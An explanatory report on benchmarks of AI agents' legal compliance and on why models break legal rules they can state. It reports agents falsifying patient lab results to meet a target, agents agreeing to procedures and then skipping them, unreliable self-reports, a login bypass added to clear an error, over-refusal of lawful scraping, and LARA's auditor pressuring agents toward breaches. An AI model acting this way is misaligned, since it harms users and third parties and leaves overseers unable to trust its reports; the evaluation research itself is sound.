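The legal basis is the US Copyright Act, which gives copyright owners the exclusive right to copy, distribute and display their work. A run counts as a violation if the agent picks a restricted photograph. The researchers labelled every photograph in advance, so scoring needed no further judgement. The score covers only the choice of photograph, not the rest of the page.

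Hui and colleagues tested 11 models with four versions of each request and ran each combination 240 times. The table gives violation rates for the website task, and the rates for the other two tasks were very similar.

| | Copyright not mentioned | Asked to follow copyright law | In a hurry | In a hurry, told not to worry about copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38.3% | 10.8% | 40.0% | 19.6% |
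| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.6% | 10.0% | 41.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.4% | 12.9% | 42.5% | 25.8% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 45.0% | 18.3% | 47.9% | 52.1% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 49.6% | 24.2% | 53.3% | 64.6% |
| People | 35.7% | 0.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% |

An agent that picked pictures at random would violate copyright half the time, and Llama-4-Scout did no better than that when the request didn't mention copyright. Claude violated copyright in 38.3% of runs, the rate expected if an agent deliberately chose a free picture in about a quarter of its runs and picked at random in the rest. When the user asked it to follow copyright law, Claude's rate fell to what would be expected if an agent deliberately chose a free picture in nearly four-fifths of its runs.

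All seven proprietary models chose fewer restricted pictures when the user told them not to worry about copyright than when the user didn't mention it. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of copyright, even a dismissive one, may make these models more careful. The four open-weight models, which anyone can download, chose more restricted pictures when told not to worry. The researchers suggest that these models put the user's instruction above the law, but that can't fully explain the result. An agent that ignored licences should choose restricted pictures about 50% of the time, unless it happened to prefer them, and Llama-4-Scout chose them 64.6% of the time.

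The human baseline came from 176 people without legal training, or about 15 for each combination of task and request. When asked to follow copyright law, only about one person in 45 chose a restricted picture. People did clearly better than the weaker models, but the sample is so small that the gap between them and the best models, which chose restricted pictures about 10% of the time, could be due to chance.

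The researchers also read 100 violations by three models. In about 45% of them, the agent never opened the copyright record. In another 25%, it saw the notice but chose the picture anyway, either because it lost track after viewing many pictures or because it assumed the user had the rights to everything in the project folder.

That assumption is defensible. A business with a stock photograph in its project folder has often paid for it, and a copyright notice names the owner, not the licence holders. The benchmark counts using the photograph as a violation because nothing in the task indicates that the user has a licence. Some of these violations are therefore better described as failures to take the safe option. A careful designer might use the photograph and ask the client to confirm the licence, which the benchmark would also score as a violation.

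### Copying pages from websites that forbid it

A grocer who wants to match a competitor's prices might ask an agent to collect them from the competitor's website. This automated copying is called scraping. Many websites forbid it in their terms of service, which are their contract with visitors, or in robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site that automated programs should not access.

In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) told agents to scrape the landing pages of 1,895 popular websites. Of these, 1,626 forbid scraping in at least one of the two documents, and the other 269 do not. A run counts as a violation if the agent fetches any ordinary page from a site that forbids scraping, so the benchmark measures what agents do. GPT-5.2 labelled the sites and judged the runs. The researchers checked 15% of the labels by hand and agreed with about 98% of those they checked.

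The table shows how often agents and people complied on the 1,626 sites. Imperial and colleagues tried eight prompts, four of which appear here.

| | Rules not mentioned | Links to the rules | Rules pasted in, with a legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0% | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Near 0% | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Near 0% | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
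| Kimi K2.5 | Near 0% | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| Grok 4.2 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | Near 0% | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
| People | 48.9% | 57.3% | 65.1% | Not tested |

Agents often read the rules without following them. With links in the prompt, GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service 82.8% of the time, but it complied on only 14.2% of the sites. Much of the problem seems to be that agents rely on robots.txt alone. On 1,024 of the 1,626 sites (63%), only the terms of service forbid scraping, so an agent that did this would wrongly conclude that it could scrape them.

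The agents' own explanations support this. In 535 of 1,260 sampled violations, the agent gave a reason. In 69.7% of those, the agent disregarded the terms of service and noted that robots.txt allowed scraping. In another 18.5%, it misread the terms as giving permission.

Imperial and colleagues do not claim that any of these runs broke the law. Whether a website's terms bind a visitor depends on the country, the purpose of the copying and several areas of law. In 2024, for example, a federal court in California held that Meta's terms did not forbid people from scraping public pages while logged out. Fetching one landing page is one of the mildest forms of scraping, and the researchers themselves used a program to collect many of the sites' terms. The near-zero rates are good evidence that agents don't look for a ban before they act, but they only weakly support the conclusion that agents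 expose users to serious legal risk.

### Ordinary requests and pressure under EU law

Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) covered more areas of law in *EU-Agent-Bench*. They wrote 60 harmless requests and expanded them to 600 by generating variations. The requests fall into six areas: data protection, copyright, competition, consumer protection, discrimination and scientific misconduct. In each case, an agent works for an organisation in the EU and can carry out the request lawfully or unlawfully.

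The benchmark judges the settings that the agent chooses when it calls a tool. For example, a tool for sharing customer records might have a setting that removes names. A fixed rubric, with citations to EU law, lists the unlawful choices. A single unlawful choice makes the whole run unlawful. The benchmark scores only the agent's first response.

Seven models acted lawfully in between 38.1% (Qwen3 14B) and 55.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of the scored runs. The paper reports this gap as 27.4 points, but the figures in its table are 17.2 points apart. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ±8 or 9 points, so the order of the models in the middle is unreliable. Larger models did not consistently do better. Qwen3 8B scored 52.7%, higher than both the 14B and 32B versions.

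Lichkovski and colleagues discarded every run in which the agent didn't call the necessary tool. In the worst-affected area, only about 30% of runs included the call. They attribute this to the generated variations, which were of lower quality than the original requests. But the rule also removes runs in which an agent declined or stopped to ask a question. Suppose an agent asks for confirmation in 40 of 100 runs and acts unlawfully in 30 of the other 60. Its legality rate would be 50%, although it acted unlawfully in only 30% of all runs.

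Lichkovski and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the text of the relevant EU provisions and told it to comply, but the legality rate barely changed. This experiment used one model, and the results were too uncertain to rule out a moderate improvement. Providing the rules had a much larger effect in ScrapeBench, possibly because a ban on scraping directly mentions what the user has asked for. A data protection provision usually doesn't mention the tool setting that would violate it, so the agent has to make that connection itself.

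Unlike EU-Agent-Bench, LARA (Legal Assessment for Real-world Agents) puts pressure on the agent to break the law. The benchmark, released by the Dutch non-profit Aithos in May 2026, places an agent in a simulated business with tools such as email and customer records. According to Euronews' *AI agents actively ignore EU law to achieve goals, study finds* (2026), six of its ten scenarios concern provisions of the EU AI Act and the other four concern the GDPR.

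In each scenario, the agent's instructions lead it towards breaking the law. One agent handles a routine phone-plan upgrade and is told to collect details of the customer's lifestyle for advertising partners. Another must book a dental appointment for an executive without letting the receptionist know that it is an AI.

In LARA, a second model, called the auditor, plays the user and makes up the results of the agent's tool calls. It steers the conversation so that the agent can reach its goal only by breaking the law. If the agent resists, the auditor tries to overcome the resistance and can read the agent's internal reasoning to find a better approach. Three AI judges then compare the agent's actions over the whole conversation, including what it tells customers, with the text of the law.

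The first results covered 12 models and more than 3,000 runs. Compliance ranged from 7% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest. A follow-up post by Aithos, *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, reports compliance of 14% to 56% for 18 models.

These figures are weak evidence of how often agents break the law in everyday use. Every LARA run contains an opportunity for a breach, an instruction that points towards it and an auditor that keeps pushing. Most everyday tasks have none of these. If one everyday task in 200 resembled a LARA scenario, and an agent broke the law in half of those, that would be one breach per 400 tasks. LARA is more useful for comparing how well models resist pressure to break the law.

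Some of LARA's legal judgements are also debatable. In one scenario, a team leader asks for an overview of employees' engagement based on their workplace messages. LARA treats this as inferring emotions at work, which the AI Act bans, and in the first results every model failed it. But the European Commission's 2025 guidelines limit that ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, and exclude the analysis of written text. The GDPR might still restrict the practice. Leaving this scenario out would raise Claude Opus 4.7's score from 54% to about 60%.

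Aithos also repeated its tests with much more legal guidance. The instructions named the jurisdiction, told the agent to follow EU law, quoted the relevant provisions and gave examples of the breaches to avoid. Average compliance rose from 31% to 44%. The best model reached almost 70%, and no open-weight model exceeded 39%.

One reader objected that the business in these tests tells the agent both to obey the law and to do something unlawful, so the results show which instruction the agent follows when the two conflict. Another reader replied that such conflicts are realistic, since a legal department might write one instruction and a marketing department the other. Both points are fair, but the scores don't measure how well an agent would comply if a business consistently wanted it to.

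Aithos then had AI judges compare the transcripts from the original tests with each model developer's usage policy. Claude Opus 4.8 broke Anthropic's policy in 2% of runs, while Grok 4.3 broke its developer's policy in 79%. No model had complied with the law in more than 56% of runs, so the choice of standard can greatly change how well behaved a model appears. The policy results are rougher than the legal ones, because nobody corrected the AI judges and many of the policies are vague or address users instead of the model.

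### Refusing lawful requests

If a benchmark contains only unlawful requests, an agent can get a perfect score by refusing everything. *Evaluating Contextual Illegality* (2026) avoids this problem by testing routine business actions that are lawful in some circumstances and unlawful in others. Its four scenarios, all from corporate law, involve editing documents, trading stock, requesting payment and approving communications.

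Suppose the grocer supplies a café that is late in paying. A reminder is normally lawful. But under US law, once the café files for bankruptcy, the grocer generally may not demand payment of the old debt. Before sending a reminder, an agent has to detect the filing and account for its effect.

The study tested models in chat, where it judged their replies, and as agents, where it judged their actions. It also compared the models with people. The best models consistently carried out the lawful requests and refused the unlawful ones. Other models did much worse in some scenarios, and some refused too many lawful requests. Models that reason before answering did better, and so did models working as agents.

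This is the most encouraging result of the five benchmarks, though it rests on only four scenarios. It also fits the finding that leading models have a good deal of legal knowledge. The result may differ from Copyright-Bench's partly because an agent choosing a photograph has to look for the fact that makes its choice unlawful.

ScrapeBench measures over-refusal on the 269 sites that don't forbid scraping. Its abstract reports that Claude Opus 4.6 refused 98.5% of the time on these sites, but only when the prompt told the agent to ignore the sites' rules. Under that prompt, Claude also refused 99.7% of the requests for sites that do forbid scraping, so those refusals don't show that it understood the rules. When the prompt included the rules without a warning, Claude followed them on 83.6% of the sites that forbid scraping and refused on only 8.2% of the sites that don't.

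People were much worse at telling the two kinds of site apart. When the task didn't mention the rules, they declined to scrape 48.9% of the forbidden sites and 38.9% of the permitted ones, a difference of 10 points. For Claude with the rules pasted in, the difference was 75 points. Much of people's apparent compliance therefore came from general caution. No agent's compliance rate exceeded 11% under the same prompt people were given, although the abstract describes people's rates as comparable to those of agents.

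The humans also had a different task from the agents. Each of the 180 participants saw 15 websites and decided whether to press a "scrape" button for each one, which presented declining as a normal choice, whereas the agents received an order to scrape. An employee whose manager gave the same order might well follow the websites' rules less often than these participants did.

### Why the scores can't be ranked

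Claude 4.5 Opus chose a free photograph in about 62% of runs on Copyright-Bench's website task when the request didn't mention the law. Claude Opus 4.6 complied almost 0% of the time in ScrapeBench, and Claude Opus 4.7 complied 54% of the time in LARA. These rates don't show how Claude's compliance changed between versions, because the three benchmarks set different tasks, under different laws, and count different behaviour as compliance.

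| Benchmark | What it judges | Kind of request | Lawful requests tested for over-refusal? | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright-Bench | A picture chosen for an artifact | Ordinary, hurried or dismissive of copyright | No | 176 people |
| EU-Agent-Bench | An action: the settings of a tool call | Ordinary | No | None |
| LARA | Actions over a conversation | Instructions lead towards a breach, and an auditor adds pressure | No | None |
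| *Evaluating Contextual Illegality* | A reply or an action | Routine, but unlawful in some circumstances | Yes | Yes |
| ScrapeBench | An action: fetching a page | Ordinary, with warnings or told to ignore the rules | Yes | 180 people |

The benchmarks also differ in the score an agent could get without considering the law. Random choice gives 50% in Copyright-Bench. In ScrapeBench, an agent that simply does what the user asks scores 0%, as would a fully obedient agent in LARA. In EU-Agent-Bench, the score depends on how many settings each tool has and how many of those settings are unlawful. A score of 50% is therefore no better than chance in Copyright-Bench, but in LARA it means the agent resisted half of the attempts to make it break the law.

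Scoring methods differ too. The fixed labels in Copyright-Bench and the fixed rubric in EU-Agent-Bench give the same verdict every time, but they don't allow for sensible responses that their designers didn't foresee. An AI judge can assess a long conversation, but it may misread the law or the facts. LARA's judges agreed with human reviewers 96.7% of the time, but the reviewers were correcting the judges' verdicts, which may have made agreement more likely. All three judges also belong to model families that LARA tests.

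Legal review doesn't remove these problems. Legal professionals helped design ScrapeBench's labels, and a team that included lawyers checked LARA's first verdicts. In both cases, it is still uncertain whether some of the conduct that counts as a failure is unlawful.

Scores from the same benchmark may not stay comparable either. Aithos plans to make the version of LARA with explicit legal instructions its main measure, so a future score of 60% would not show an improvement on the 54% from May 2026. Websites also change their terms, and Imperial and colleagues advise anyone who reuses ScrapeBench to collect the terms again.

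None of the five benchmarks measures the default compliance of a finished artifact, and none measures the application gap.

### What a benchmark of lawful artifacts would need

Suppose a benchmark includes the grocer's request for a sign-up page. The agent builds the same page for a grocer with four employees in Munich and for one in Ohio. It would need different answer keys for the two:

| Feature of the page | Munich | Ohio |
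|---|---|---|
| Box for marketing emails already ticked | Unlawful | Generally lawful |
| Order button says only "Confirm" | Unlawful | Generally lawful |
| Customers can cancel only by telephone | Unlawful | Depends on whether this counts as a simple way to stop the charges |
| Email field has no label for screen readers | Exempt from the European Accessibility Act because the business is so small | Possible breach of the Americans with Disabilities Act |

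Lawyers qualified in each jurisdiction would have to write these keys and include the date each rule took effect. At least two of them should assess each point that needs judgement, and the benchmark should report how often they disagree. "Unclear" must be a possible verdict, or disputed law will be scored as settled, as it is in LARA's scenario about workplace messages.

The requests should sound like real customers' requests and not mention the law. But they need to include the facts that determine what the law requires, such as where the business is, how many people it employs, what it sells and which discounts are real. The shop components in *Deception at Scale* lacked such facts. Some requests should deliberately leave out a necessary fact, and an agent would pass if it asked for the fact or clearly marked the gap for the user to fill.

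Testers would have to use the finished page as well as read its code. They would place an order, refuse tracking, try to cancel and navigate with a screen reader. They should also check that the page works, because a page with no order form would pass a check for unlawful order buttons.

The benchmark should count refusals and unfinished pages separately instead of discarding them. It should also record unnecessary restrictions, because an agent that applied the strictest rule everywhere could avoid every breach without knowing how the law differs between jurisdictions. For example, adding a consent box that the law doesn't require in Ohio isn't a breach, but the grocer may lose subscribers because of it.

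A single overall percentage would hide too much. Suppose 20 rules apply to a page and an agent follows each of them 97% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, only about 54% of its pages will have no breaches, and that is the figure the grocer cares about. Results for each rule would also show whether the breaches are serious, which neither percentage does.

Each agent should build each page several times, since accessibility scores in the study of 90 agent-built websites varied considerably between identical runs. To measure the gap between knowing the rules and applying them, testers should ask about the rules after the agent builds the page or in a fresh session, so that the questions don't remind it of the law.

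A useful human baseline would come from giving the same request to professional web developers and to untrained people using an ordinary website builder. Comparing an agent with the developers would show whether it is a safe substitute for hiring one. The comparison with untrained people matters more for a grocer who could never afford a developer.

The organisers should keep some of the requests secret, as Lichkovski and colleagues do with part of EU-Agent-Bench, so that developers can't train models on them. They would also have to revise the answer keys whenever the law changes. A German shop page that was lawful in May 2026 might have been unlawful by July, because the EU's requirement for an online withdrawal function took effect in between.

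## Why do models break rules they know?

A leading model that writes a page for German customers with the marketing consent box already ticked can very probably state the rule it has broken. It may break the rule because it learned from unlawful pages, or because its training rewarded code that works, whether or not it is lawful. The request may also give it no reason to consider the law, or may emphasise increasing sales. The model may not check the finished page, or may not know the rule well enough to apply it.

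### Calculating the application gap

The application gap is a conditional probability:

P(artifact breaks the rule | model states the rule correctly)

The vertical bar means "given that".

In a hypothetical example, a model builds 100 pages, each subject to one legal rule, and answers a question about each page's rule in a separate session. It states the rule correctly for 90 of the pages but breaks it on 36 of those 90. The application gap is 36 ÷ 90, or 40%.

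Suppose the model also breaks the rule on 4 of the 10 pages where it doesn't know the rule. A researcher who published only averages would report 90% knowledge and 60% compliance. Subtracting one from the other gives 30 points, but the gap is the share of pages with known rules where the model breaks them, and the averages don't show how many of the 40 breaches fell on those pages. If all 10 pages with unknown rules were unlawful, the other 30 breaches would fall on the 90 pages with known rules, a gap of 33%. If none were, all 40 would, a gap of 44%.

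That range is narrow only because the model knew almost every rule. If it had known 60 of the 100 rules and broken 40, the gap could be anything from 0% to 67%.

The share of breaches in which the model knew the rule is also misleading, because it can be high even when breaches are rare. In the example, the model knew the rule in 36 of the 40 breaches, or 90%. Teaching the model more rules would not have prevented those 36. But if the model broke just one rule in 100 pages and knew that rule, the share would be 100% and the application gap about 1%.

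### The closest measurements

No published study appears to have measured the gap between the legal rules models know and those they apply in the code and content they produce. The nearest evidence comes from software security. Users seldom mention security rules, and software can work without following them, which is also true of many legal duties.

In *SoK: AI Secure Code Generation*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models 6,382 questions about secure coding, had the same models write programs, and tested those programs with attacks. The models' average knowledge scores ranged from 86% to 97%. The researchers report a gap of 47.9 points between knowledge and secure, working code for short functions, and a gap of 72.9 points for whole web applications.

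These gaps are differences between averages, and they count programs that don't work as failures. Only 52.6% of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's web applications worked, so much of the larger gap reflects difficulty building applications. Of those that worked, 35% failed the security tests, which is closer to the grocer's problem because those applications did their job but broke a rule.

*Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) tested both whether a model recognized a harm and whether it would help cause it in the same scenario, but the study covered harmful projects in general rather than lawbreaking specifically. It tested five open-weight models, ranging from 12 to 70 billion parameters, on 20 scenarios in each of seven areas. One prompt for each scenario asked the model to identify the harm and recommend protections, and another asked for help causing it. Google's Gemma 3, one of the five models, graded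 all the answers, including its own.

The table shows how often a model clearly identified the harm in the first version and gave substantive guidance in the second.

| Area | Recognised the harm and still gave guidance (of 100 model–scenario pairs) |
|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 4 |
| Corruption | 13 |
| Environmental crime | 14 |
| Election manipulation | 14 |
| Labour abuses | 39 |
| Scientific fraud | 53 |
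| Surveillance | 79 |

These are shares of all pairs, including those in which the model didn't recognise the harm. The application gap corresponds to the rate among only the pairs in which it did, which must be at least as high. For surveillance, that rate is at least 79%.

Widely used commercial models probably give harmful guidance much less often. Bugaud repeated the test on five of them through GitHub's Copilot tool, and their average rates ranged from 0.2% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 12.6% (GPT-4.1). Copilot's own instructions and filters may explain some of the difference. No human checked the grades in either test.

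Bugaud's results show that recognising a problem doesn't reliably stop a model from contributing to it, but the percentages don't apply to artifacts. A model that helped with surveillance was doing what the user had asked, whereas the grocer never asked for a ticked box, so a model could have left it empty without disobeying any instruction. A model might therefore refuse every harmful request in Bugaud's test and still tick the box, or comply with those requests and leave the box empty.

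The models helped least in the four areas with dedicated US criminal statutes and most in the two without them, which may be relevant to consumer and privacy law. Most of the grocer's duties are also outside criminal law, so safety training may have focused on them less. This is a guess based on seven areas that Bugaud chose partly because their legal status differed.

### Ignorance and missing cues

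The application gap counts only rules the model can state, so complete ignorance of a rule can't contribute to it, but partial ignorance can. Patir and colleagues describe a model that had to stop visitors from inserting extra lines into the technical header of a web page. The model checked the visitor's text, as the general principle requires, but tested for the wrong property and let the attack through. The equivalent in privacy law would be a page that asks for consent but loads the tracker before the visitor answers.

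If models break rules they know mainly because nothing in the request prompts them to apply the rule, a reminder with no legal content should help a lot. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this for security in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*. Six commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, wrote safe code 21.8% of the time when the prompt didn't mention security. A general request for secure code raised the rate to 84.3%. The rate reached 95.4% when another model first named the risks in each task and the prompt included standard advice on them.

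The general request gave the models no new information about security, so they must already have had most of the knowledge they needed. But the 21.8% figure overstates how unsafe ordinary code is, because some of the tasks asked for a dangerous method. The grader was also a small language model that agreed with human labels on only 84% of a sample of generated code.

Xu and colleagues found that reminders had a smaller effect in a stricter test that ran the programs. Six open-weight models produced at least one secure, working solution in ten attempts on 49.7% of tasks without a reminder, 61.9% with a general security reminder and 69.6% with a reminder that named the specific risks.

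The reminder also has to be relevant. On the first set of tasks, four open-weight models wrote safe code 91.2% of the time with advice on the right risks and 44.2% of the time with advice on randomly chosen ones. With only the names of the right risks, they wrote safe code 88.0% of the time. For the grocer's page, this suggests that the words "marketing consent" might work nearly as well as the full text of the consent rule, though nobody has tested that.

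*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, by Deng, Fan and Meng, supports the same explanation with flaws from real applications. The researchers read the code and history behind 1,186 vulnerabilities and sorted them by apparent cause:

| Class | Share | Security example | Possible legal equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory defects | 13.5% | The agent protects new parts of an application but leaves 11 older ones open | The checkout waits for consent before tracking, but the home page doesn't |
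| Objective defects | 23.1% | The agent adds a way around the login to get rid of an error | The agent removes a consent check because it blocks the visitor statistics |
| Knowledge defects | 63.4% | The agent puts outside text into a page without making it safe | The agent ticks the marketing box |

Most of the "knowledge defects" class consists of what the researchers call hidden security rules, which are requirements that the user's request didn't mention. The model may have known these rules, so ignorance may not be the main cause of these defects, despite the name.

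Deng and colleagues then recreated the situations behind 70 of the vulnerabilities and had an agent redo the work, changing one condition at a time over 1,680 runs. The agent reintroduced the original vulnerability in 25.7% of runs when given a short, non-expert prompt. Adding that the code should be "ready for production" cut this to 11.0%. For hidden rules, the rate fell from 24.2% to 6.1%. The prompt didn't mention any of the rules, so ignorance of them can't explain the drop.

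There is less legal evidence, and it is less consistent. Asking models to comply with copyright law greatly reduced violations in Copyright-Bench, but quoting the relevant provisions barely changed one model's conduct in EU-Agent-Bench. The best-supported explanation is still that models lack a cue to apply the rules, mainly because researchers have changed the cue and seen the results change.

### Bad examples and narrow rewards

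Models learn to code partly from code that breaks the rules. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025) calls this the root cause of insecure AI-written code. It gives the example of models that, when asked for an encryption function, use weak methods and write the secret key into the code, both of which are common in public examples.

Models don't consistently break rules at about the same rate as people, which they should if they simply copied average human practice. Huq and colleagues note that earlier studies found AI-written code slightly more accessible than human code, while *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) cites studies that found more security problems in AI-written code. Some of the difference may come from which human code the studies used for comparison.

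Training data also contains good examples, and a short reminder can make a model follow them. Bad examples may therefore explain what a model does by default, but not a limit on what it can do. To show that bad examples cause the default, researchers would have to change the training data, and none of these studies did.

The default may also come from how models are rewarded in training. Developers reward models for code that a program can verify as correct. If those checks cover only whether the code works, training doesn't reward the model for leaving the marketing box empty. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) makes the same argument about security.

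The reward explanation predicts that models will meet the requirements someone tests and neglect the rest. *DevIntent* (2026) found this pattern on 49 small programming problems, each with a constraint that the instructions left out. Claude Sonnet 4.6's code passed the stated tests 94.3% of the time but violated a hidden constraint on 54.5% of the problems. GPT-4.1's figures were 92.7% and 63.5%.

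The failures were also consistent. Each model wrote five solutions per problem, and on 45 of 47 problems either all of Sonnet's working solutions violated a hidden constraint or none did. Occasional carelessness would have produced more mixed results. But a missing cue or bad training examples could produce the same pattern, so it doesn't show that rewards are the cause. Hidden intentions also differ from law because a model can't look them up.

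*Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) found that models' code passed more tests when the prompt included some of the tests, even when the models were told not to use them. This is consistent with a strong drive to pass tests, but seeing a test also makes the task clearer, and a model can't easily ignore what it has read.

### Agents that promise and don't deliver

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) offers a more ambitious version of the reward explanation. Shin gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, instructions on how to do a task and compared their replies with logs of what they did. One task required them to read 50 files one at a time. In 60 sessions of the default version, the models usually agreed to do this but never did.

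Shin's "compliance gap" is the share of sessions in which a model agrees minus the share in which it complies. Unlike the application gap, it is a difference between two averages, and it concerns promises instead of knowledge.

Average compliance across the six models was 97% when they had to record a reason for each decision, but 4% when they had to find and mask personal data before analysing it. Shin argues that training rewards models for the text they write, not the steps they take, so they follow procedures that make the text look better, such as recording reasons, and skip those that don't, such as masking data first.

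The pattern fits Shin's explanation, but Shin never tested it by changing a model's rewards. Shin shows mathematically that a reward based only on text gives a model no incentive to follow the procedure. But such a reward gives no incentive to disobey either, so the argument doesn't support Shin's claim that disobedience is inevitable. Developers can also reward agents for the results of their actions, which the argument doesn't cover.

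The default was easy to change. When the prompt also said not to read the files in batches, four of the six models complied in 90% to 100% of sessions, although GPT-4o never did and Llama 3.3 rarely did. A single correction during the session worked in all 30 attempts. Removing the tool for reading files in batches raised average compliance from 0% to about 75%. Having a shortcut available evidently affects compliance, whatever led the models to prefer it.

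A newer paper, *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), reports far fewer broken promises. Three models committed strongly to following their rules in every run, but broke them under pressure in 2.9% (Gemma), 5.5% (DeepSeek) and 6.2% (GLM) of runs. The tasks differ too much from Shin's to show that models have improved.

Neither set of percentages measures how often a web page will be unlawful. The user in Shin's test stated the procedure, but the grocer didn't state a legal rule. However, an agent's account of its own work is unreliable in both cases. Nine people who read only the models' replies failed, by majority vote, to identify any of 15 sessions in which the model had complied. If an agent tells the grocer that the page follows privacy law, the grocer can't verify that from the message, but a lawyer could inspect the page.

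### Pressure to sell

The shop-component study found that sales goals make deceptive designs more common, but even without a sales goal, more than half of the components had them. The grocer's request didn't mention sales goals either, so pressure can't be the whole explanation.

Pressure can lead agents to break rules they have been given. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 workplace tasks, each with a performance target and explicit constraints. In one task, an agent recruiting for a medical trial had to invite 50 eligible patients, but only 30 qualified. One model changed the laboratory results of 25 others, describing the original results as data entry errors.

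The share of runs with violations ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Ignorance of the constraints is unlikely to be the cause, because the instructions stated them. Many models also judged their own conduct unethical when they reviewed it later.

Each task came in two versions, one that required the result and one that only described it as desirable. The softer wording didn't consistently reduce violations. GPT-5.5 broke constraints in 25.0% of runs with the softer wording and 17.5% when the result was required. Since both versions contained a target, the benchmark can't show how many violations the target itself caused. It also measures actions, often outright falsification, which are very different from an agent leaving out a cancellation link.

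### Unchecked work

In Huq and colleagues' study, agents built 90 websites and never checked their accessibility. Checking would presumably have caught many faults, but telling agents to check may not be enough. In Deng and colleagues' replay, flaws returned 23.8% of the time when the agent was told to review its changes, compared with 25.7% without that instruction, a difference that could easily be chance.

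Xu and colleagues had open-weight models review their own drafts for security problems and fix any they found. The final code was safe 54.9% of the time, compared with 91.2% when the prompt named the relevant risks in advance. A general review seems to have the same problem as the original request, because the model still has to recall the relevant rule before it can check for a breach.

Agents sometimes break a rule even after thinking of it. In 90 of the 434 runs in which a flaw returned (20.7%), the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment. Neither ignorance nor a missing cue can explain these runs. The 20.7% is again a share of failures, not of cases in which the agent knew the rule, so it isn't an application gap. Agents recognised the risk in at least this share of the failures, since an agent can recognise a risk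 without mentioning it.

A warning may be reasonable when the agent needs a fact that only the user knows. But the warning is much less useful to a grocer who doesn't read the code if the agent left it there as a comment.

Some rules are also hard to carry out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap" in which a model writes a correct step-by-step method and then fails to follow it. This could explain why an agent misses one of the many places where a deleted customer's data remains, but it can't explain the ticked box, which takes only one small change to untick.

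### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could separate these explanations by having an agent build many small-business pages, each subject to a known rule. They would change one thing at a time, starting from a baseline request that describes the business without mentioning the law or sales.

| Change | Explanation it tests | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
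| Add "This page must be lawful" | Missing cue | Breaches of known rules fall sharply |
| Add the text of the rule as well | Ignorance | Breaches fall further, mainly for rules the model couldn't state |
| Add a sales target | Pressure to sell | Breaches rise, mainly of rules that cost the business sales |
| Require a review of the finished page, with or without a list of rules | Failure to check | Breaches fall even without the list |
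| Train one copy of a model on lawful pages and another on typical pages | Bad examples | The first copy breaks fewer rules without a reminder |
| Reward one copy for working pages and another for pages that are also lawful | Narrow rewards | The second copy breaks fewer rules without a reminder |

The last two changes require access to a model's training, so researchers would probably use a small open-weight model. They should test the copies on rules that the special training didn't cover. Otherwise a copy could do well merely because it had been trained on the test rules.

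After the model builds each page, the researchers would ask it in fresh sessions what the rule requires, which rules apply to the grocer's request, and whether the finished page breaks the rule. A model that answers only the first question correctly knows the rule but doesn't connect it to the task. A model that answers all three correctly but still built an unlawful page could have caught the breach, which suggests that it had other priorities or didn't check its work. The researchers should ask the first question in several different ways, so that a lucky guess doesn't count as knowledge.

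To reliably detect a fall in the application gap from 40% to 30%, the experiment would need about 350 pages per version, counting only pages on which the model knew the rule. It would need more if many of the pages were nearly identical.

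## Can instructions or training make models comply?

People who want the grocer's sign-up page to be lawful can intervene at five points. The table starts with the method anyone can use and ends with one that requires access to the model itself.

| Where the method acts | What it does for the grocer's page | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Adds "make this page lawful" or "leave the marketing box empty" | The grocer |
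| Standing instructions | Puts the same rule in a file that the agent loads for every task | The grocer or the company that sells the tool |
| Retrieved legal text | Finds the consent rule and adds it to the prompt | Mainly the company that sells the tool |
| Checks on the output | Tests the finished page and sends faults back for repair | The company that sells the tool, or a developer |
| Training | Changes the model so that it leaves the box empty without a reminder | Whoever trains the model |

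### Asking for compliance in the request

Adding a sentence of instruction to the request is easy and sometimes works well. Asking agents to follow copyright law cut the best models' violations in Copyright-Bench from about 40% to about 10%. But instructions to respect human values had no statistically clear effect on deceptive designs in shop components. One plausible reason is that an agent told to follow copyright law can look up a picture's licence, while an agent given a list of values still has to work out which part of a deal banner needs to change.

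General instructions work poorly for duties that depend on context. A shop may give a courier a customer's address but not their order history, so "protect privacy" can't mean sharing nothing. *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a study of how often models disclose personal details inappropriately. GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% with one task to 9.6% with 40, and reached 25.1% when the model ran the same prompt five times. Telling models to be careful about privacy did not solve this, because they tended to share everything or nothing.

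### Instructions that apply to every task

Coding agents usually load certain files at the start of a session, such as AGENTS.md in the project folder, so a rule in that file reaches the model even if the user never mentions it. The accessibility Skills that Huq and colleagues tested work similarly. They raised accessibility scores, although one of them also broke some of the websites. Companies can also build such guidance into their tools. *CodeA11y* (2025) describes an accessibility extension for GitHub's Copilot and reports that novice developers who used it were significantly more likely to create accessible interfaces.

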